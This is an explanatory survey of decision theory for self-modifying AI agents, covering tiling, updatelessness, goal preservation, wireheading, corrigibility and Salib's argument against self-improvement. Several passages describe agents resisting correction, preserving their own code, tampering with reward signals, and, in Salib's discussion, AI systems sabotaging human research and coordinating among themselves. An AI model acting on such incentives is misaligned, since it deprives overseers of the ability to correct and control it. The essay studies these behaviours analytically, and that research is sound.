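This result respects the Vingean principle better than the first theorem does, because the program doesn't need to know tonight which road it will take. Demski and colleagues still call Faith in Joint Argmax almost a violation of the principle, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. If the van program wasn't sure it would compare the roads correctly, and so expected only 42 parcels from "whichever road I choose", it would gain 2 parcels by its own estimate by committing to the hill road tonight.

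They also concede that the limits on self-modification are severe and that they assume every modification is certain to work. They expect to be able to relax the limits, but doubt that a learning agent could do without any, because it can never observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The proof also requires the agent to form expectations about its own expectations. The scheme of Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, might make this consistent, but no machine could compute it.

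According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. Instead, it gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. An unsigned online note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces the requirement of perfect foresight with an allowed shortfall ε. The agent then never prefers a self-modification by more than ε, just as the van program's shortfall of 2 parcels limited what it could expect to gain. That step is sound, but the note's claim that learning drives the shortfall towards zero on average depends on much longer proofs and further assumptions.

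### An updateless agent that is still thinking

All three theorems describe agents that can calculate the expectations in their formulas. Demski and colleagues want a theorem for agents with logical uncertainty, and they start from logical induction. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then. A UDT agent that used them as its prior would be bound by commitments it would have made knowing almost nothing.

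They use another version of the mugging to describe what they want instead. The coin is now biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If, after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done given the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should learn from those tosses and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice tosses, that probability is 11/12 and paying would lose 83 cents on average, so an agent using UDT 1.1 refuses. But the same agent ignores the evidence and pays if Omega's reward depends on how it would respond to every possible run of practice tosses.

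An updateless agent should treat its own finished calculations in the same way, and use what it has worked out unless it has a good reason not to. Nobody has shown how to build such an agent. It isn't even clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. One could treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence stating the whole list would be longer than any the agent had yet given a probability. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished construction that deals with this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with further conditions on the agent's beliefs, it will lead to a more realistic theorem. Demski and Martín Soto made an earlier attempt, but it produced no tiling theorem, and they don't consider the resulting version of UDT very good.

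*Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes a compromise in which the agent changes some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it sees. It acknowledges that plain UDT, "in some senses, does not learn". *Abram Demski*, Demski's profile at the research training programme MATS, describes work on agents that do update, in which one logical inductor represents human progress and another represents AI progress. The aim is to find out when one inductor should trust the other.

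### Is self-approval a fair test?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. By the standards of causal decision theory (CDT), agents should stop using it as soon as they can. Yudkowsky and Soares give CDT some credit for exposing its own flaws, but they think a theory that rejects itself is a poor standard of rational choice. Demski and colleagues similarly hold that a rule that recommends switching to another rule is in some sense inconsistent. This also matters to them for a practical reason, because designers can't count on a machine to keep following a rule that it would replace at the first opportunity.

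Many philosophers reply that the right rule for choosing actions needn't be the best rule to have installed in oneself. In 1984 Derek Parfit described a man whose family is threatened by a robber who wants him to open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but this doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. On this view, a causal agent that rewrites itself before meeting Newcomb's predictor is making a useful change of the same kind, and nothing is wrong with the theory that recommends it.

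Yudkowsky and Soares say they would endorse self-binding if it were the only way to do better. They think a better decision theory makes it unnecessary, because an agent that already takes one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't need to bind itself to do so. They also find it odd to call a theory correct if one should hide its textbooks from loved ones, who might believe it and do worse.

In a critique of their theory, William MacAskill argues that a causal theorist can hold that defecting is the right action in a prisoner's dilemma and also that the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. Wolfgang Schwarz, another critic of the theory, suggested that a designer could protect a causal agent from blackmail by making it vengeful, which would change its desires but not its decision rule.

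Demski answers MacAskill in a later essay, *coherent care*. If decision theory is about giving advice, one can ask only what an agent already in some situation should do next, but if it is about designing agents, one has to put a whole decision procedure into a problem and see what happens to it. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. An adviser can tell an agent that sees a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other to take both. But if the predictor is reliable, an agent designed to follow that advice never sees the million.

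This is a good argument about what to build, but it doesn't refute MacAskill's distinction, because he already agrees that one should build the cooperator. They still disagree about whether "rational" should describe the single act or the design. Demski also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions conflict. A causal agent that would give something up to bind its later self has such a conflict.

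Whether an agent approves of its own decision rule also depends on the problems it expects to face. An updateless agent would install CDT if it expected a predictor to give a million dollars to every program containing CDT, whatever the program did. Defenders of the test call that problem unfair and Newcomb's problem fair, because Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent chooses. The distinction is reasonable, but it means one must decide which problems are fair before applying the test.

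The test is also too easy to pass, so passing it is weaker evidence for a rule than failing it is against one. A program that always takes the first action on its list and never considers changing itself passes. The causal agent's successor from Monday may pass too. It already follows the policy that looked best on Monday, so by reasoning like that of the first theorem it has nothing to gain from another rewrite, even though it still treats Sunday's predictor differently from Tuesday's.

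A causal agent might sometimes avoid failing by changing its beliefs about itself. Suppose Omega predicts the agent by running a simulation in which the agent hears that the coin has landed heads. An agent that hears this can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, and cares what the real agent receives, then paying has a causal value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 dollars, so it pays. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how far beliefs of this kind can lead a causal agent to the policy that was best in advance. The agent loses this reason to pay if Omega instead predicts by proving something about its code, because then there is no simulation that the agent could be.

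CDT and EDT need only the agent's current beliefs (and, for CDT, its views about causes), whereas UDT also needs a prior. Demski admits in *coherent care* that needing a prior is a real drawback. If Omega used a digit of π instead of a coin, an updateless agent's choice would depend on whether its prior already contained that digit, and nobody has settled which mathematical facts a prior should include.

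He also allows for an agent that refuses to pay Omega. Such an agent may care only about the real world, so once the coin has landed heads, it gives no weight to the 100 dollars it would have received after tails. Its refusal needn't conflict with its earlier purpose, because that purpose was always to do well in whichever world turned out to be real. If this is right, we need to know what an agent cares about to tell whether it would keep its decision rule.

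## Whether an agent would keep its goals when it rewrites itself

An agent's goals are also part of its code, so an agent that can rewrite its decision rule can usually rewrite its goals too. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent has to decide on a change before making it, so it can judge the change only by its present goal. If it wants staples, it has a reason to reject a change that would stop it wanting them, because its successor would probably make fewer. This holds even if the agent has no attachment to its goal, as long as it can predict what its successor would do. Omohundro also expected goal-seeking systems to develop a drive to model their own operation.

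### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematics to find out where it fails. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. It adds up the utility it expects at every later step, multiplying by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. They define three agents, which value an action as follows:

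- Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γ · V(h, π)]
- Ignorant: E[uₜ(h) + γ · V(h, π)]
- Realistic: E[uₜ(h) + γ · V(h, πₜ₊₁)]

Here h is the history up to and including the next observation, uₜ is the current utility function, and uₜ₊₁ is the one the agent will have after the action. V is the value of everything that follows. The hedonistic and ignorant agents calculate V as if they would follow their plan π however they modified themselves. The realistic agent uses πₜ₊₁, the policy that the action installs.

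Suppose an agent that wants staples expects to make 100 of them if it keeps its goal. If it adopts the goal of making paperclips, it will make 5 staples and 1,000 paperclips.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Change |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |
| Realistic | 100 | 5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent scores the future by whatever goal it will have then, so it counts the paperclips. It could do even better by adopting a utility function that gives every situation the highest score. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is always an optimal choice for such an agent. In their example, a chess program uses a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function with the constant 1. It then has no reason to play chess, and in the worst case it acts only to survive and keep receiving its score.

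The ignorant agent judges outcomes by the number of staples but assumes that it will keep making staples even if it changes its goal. Keeping the goal and changing it look equally good to the agent, so it may adopt the paperclip goal by accident and end up with 5 staples.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function. Every observation has a positive probability in the model, so installing a policy that would choose badly after some observation has a lower expected value than keeping the current one. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy could still have bad plans for situations that never arise.

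*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The conclusion depends largely on that condition, which would also stop the ignorant agent from changing in the staple example. The later theorem holds however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise the quantity that measures performance. The theorem is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's argument requires an agent to foresee the effects of a change and judge them by its present goal.

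### When the agent mispredicts its successor

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) distinguishes agents that foresee changes to their own policy from agents that don't. A "self-corruption aware" agent predicts what will happen if it adopts a policy now, allowing for anything that may later alter the policy, while an unaware agent predicts what would happen if it followed the policy forever.

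Between the two lies an agent that knows it can change but misjudges how. Suppose the staple agent considers a faster planning routine that would raise its output to 110 staples. There is a probability p that installing the routine also turns its goal into making paperclips, which would leave 5 staples. The expected number of staples is

110(1 − p) + 5p = 110 − 105p

so the change is worth making only if p is below about 9.5 per cent. If the agent believes that p is 1 per cent, it expects about 109 staples and installs the routine. If p is really 30 per cent, the true expectation is 78.5. The agent has risked its goal without ever preferring paperclips.

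Such a mistake is unusually hard to correct. If the agent had only misjudged the routine's speed, it would notice the low output and restore the old code. But once its goal has changed, it uses the new goal to decide whether to restore the old code, and going back would mean nearly 1,000 fewer paperclips.

Everitt and colleagues assume in their theorem about realistic agents that the agent knows what each modification does, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has to learn this. They name such an agent as a next step. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposes agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. He uses this framework to discourage them from corrupting the source of their rewards.

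An accurate self-model is not enough to make an agent keep its goal. The hedonistic agent may predict its paperclip-making future perfectly and choose it for that reason. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could also model its own modification correctly and still calculate the ignorant values. An agent reliably keeps its goal only if it uses its self-model to evaluate actions and judges the results by its current goal.

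### A stable goal that the agent can satisfy by cheating

With realistic values, the chess program would leave its utility function alone. But if that function counts reported wins, the program might still alter the software that reports them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied this problem by giving idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with ones it chooses.

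An agent that maximises a reward signal, if given a box that lets it write its own observations, will use the box to set the signal to its maximum, 1. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has the box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is one half. Agents that seek a goal defined by their observations, or that try to predict their observations correctly, also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge does not use it constantly, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself.

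Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and receives no reward. The reward-seeking agent can get full reward from the box for as long as its own code survives. It therefore makes the same choices as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Such an agent may stop exploring, because once it thinks it likely enough that some action would delete its code, it never tries that action again and never learns whether the danger was real. (They offer these results as arguments about idealised agents, with proofs only where they could find them.)

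Their companion paper of the same year, *Universal agents and utility functions*, is about agents that modify themselves. It describes the "Simpleton Gambit", a bargain that offers an agent maximal utility if it agrees to become a simpleton. An agent that values only its reward signal has no reason to refuse, even if it is realistic, because the simpleton would receive the full reward. An agent that values actual staples should accept only if the bargain produces them. Preserving a utility function therefore doesn't preserve an agent's abilities or the purpose its designers had in mind.

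### When a well-informed agent would change its goals

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its observations depend on which modifications it has made. This rules out goals that refer to the agent's own code. For example, an agent whose present goal is to be something that wants paperclips would have a reason to change its goal to wanting paperclips. The assumption also rules out cases where other agents can read the agent's code and respond to it.

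Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that a highly capable AI system might modify its utility function to become better at cooperating, bargaining, promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. This works only if others can observe at least part of the function. Suppose an agent that values only staples would make 100 of them without extra steel. A supplier will deliver more steel only to an agent whose goal counts pairs of one staple and one paperclip, because the supplier expects any other agent to use all the steel for staples. With the new goal and the extra steel, the agent would make 130 pairs. These include 130 staples, so the agent accepts the new goal by its current standard.

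The terms of the new goal matter because, if it counted staples and paperclips separately, the successor might find paperclips easier to make and produce no staples. How well the bargain serves the agent therefore depends on how accurately the agent predicts its successor's behavior. For much the same reason, agents rewrote their decision rules before meeting Newcomb's predictor.

A second kind of change comes from learning that the world differs from the description the goal relies on. Suppose the van program defines "delivered" as "at the address", using a map on which every address is one house. It later learns that some addresses are blocks of flats. One revised goal might count a parcel left in the entrance hall as delivered, and another might count only parcels left at the right door. Both agree with the old goal about every house, so the old goal doesn't determine which is the better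 replacement. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontological crisis. Omohundro's argument gives little guidance here, since the agent can't keep its goal unchanged and still apply it to flats.

An agent may also be unsure what it ought to value. Suppose the staple agent's owner will decide tomorrow whether to ask for staples or paperclips, and the agent thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of staples and a 40 per cent chance of paperclips. It can make 100 of either item if it starts now, or 95 if it waits for the decision. An agent whose goal is to make whatever the owner wants expects 60 useful items from starting on staples now and 95 from waiting, so it waits.

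A different design would fix today's estimate as the utility function, with each staple worth 0.6 and each paperclip 0.4. Starting now is worth 60. Waiting is worth only 0.6 × 57 + 0.4 × 38 = 49.4, because the agent counts the owner's possible choice of paperclips as a loss, so it would rather start now and ignore the answer. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

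The safer design keeps one goal throughout and changes only its estimate of what that goal requires. *value learners and wireheading* points out that a rule for changing utility functions in response to experience is itself equivalent to a single utility function over whole histories. Real agents have to approximate that function, and one simple approximation fails. Suppose that on Monday the agent values outcomes by the estimate it expects to have three days later, on Thursday. On Tuesday it would use Friday's estimate. On Monday the agent prefers to stay with Thursday's, so it rewrites itself to look only two days ahead on Tuesday and one on Wednesday, and by Thursday it has stopped learning.

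Designers face the same difficulty when they discover that they have given an agent the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and several co-authors call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the incentive that rational agents have by default to resist. The more accurately an ordinary realistic agent predicts how a correction would change its behaviour, the more reason it has to prevent the correction.

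An agent can also become harder to correct without resisting correction. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that can change the set of rules they are able to learn. In the paper's example, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. A polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels on 20 points, so a perfect fit would be no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly.

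They prove that an agent that modifies itself keeps the standard guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the full set of rules it could come to use has limited capacity. Capacity is roughly the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. They suggest accepting a modification only if it improves results on separate data and keeps capacity under a cap set by the amount of data available.

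*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this to human feedback. If the agent has expanded itself too far, it may fit a finite set of corrections without behaving better in new cases. But it may still learn from real data after losing a guarantee that covers every source of data. Large neural networks, for example, often generalise well even though they could fit random labels.

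### Whether the risk would stop an agent from improving itself

If an agent can't check what a rewrite would do to its goals, it may prefer not to rewrite itself. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. People fear a more capable AI system because it may have different goals from theirs and be better at achieving them. A system considering a more capable successor faces the same danger.

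Copying an agent's goal into its successor may not help the agent achieve that goal. If the agent wants to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal would compete with it for steel. The main difficulty Salib raises is that a trained system may not pursue the goal its training rewarded. In one experiment he cites, an AI agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were always scarcer than chests during training. When researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

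A system trained to make paperclips might have come to value bending metal. If it trained a successor on the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would score better in training, but the first system would get less of what it wants. To prevent this, the first system would have to find its own learned goal among billions of parameters, which nobody knows how to do. Salib's argument depends on the system having a poor model of its own goals. If it could read them accurately and check that its successor shared them, it would no longer have this reason to refuse to train a successor.

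Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognise the danger, then to improve themselves, and only later to give a successor the right goals. Recognising the danger takes only some understanding of goals and capability, which self-improvement requires anyway. He expects alignment to come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, at least if the systems have any influence over it. On the Lawfare podcast he said more cautiously that the danger of recursive self-improvement would be "somewhat lower" if recognition came first.

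An agent may have reason to improve itself even if doing so puts its goal at risk. Suppose an agent that wants to make staples would make 100 as it is, while an improved version would make 300 if it kept the goal and 5 if it didn't. Improving itself would then increase the expected number of staples as long as the chance of losing the goal was below about 68 per cent. An agent that expected people to replace it soon anyway would accept an even higher risk. Salib's conclusion holds only if the danger is large compared with the benefit, and he doesn't estimate either.

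Many improvements also leave the learned goals largely unchanged. Coding agents that rewrite their own tools keep the same language model. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively safe improvement, though he thinks that running much faster could itself give a system new priorities. In a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, he argues that a system improving in small steps could not rely on turning back if its values drifted, because the successor would want to keep its new goals. The system would have to detect the change just before it happened, which again requires reading its own parameters.

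As evidence that systems will recognise the danger, Salib notes that most people understand the argument and that GPT-4 could explain it. But a model can explain a risk without acting on it. Existing coding agents edit themselves because researchers give them the task, so their behaviour doesn't show what an agent acting on its own goals would choose.

Even if every AI system preferred not to improve itself, each might do so for fear of falling behind the others. Salib suggests that the systems could avoid such a race by showing one another their code, and might even sabotage human research that threatened to replace them. He notes that the relevant code may be hard to interpret. This weakens the proposal considerably, because systems that could read one another's goals reliably could probably also check a successor's goals, and would then have much less reason to refuse to improve. His other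 suggestions don't depend on interpreting code. Exact copies could predict one another without reading it, and the first system able to improve itself might have no rivals.
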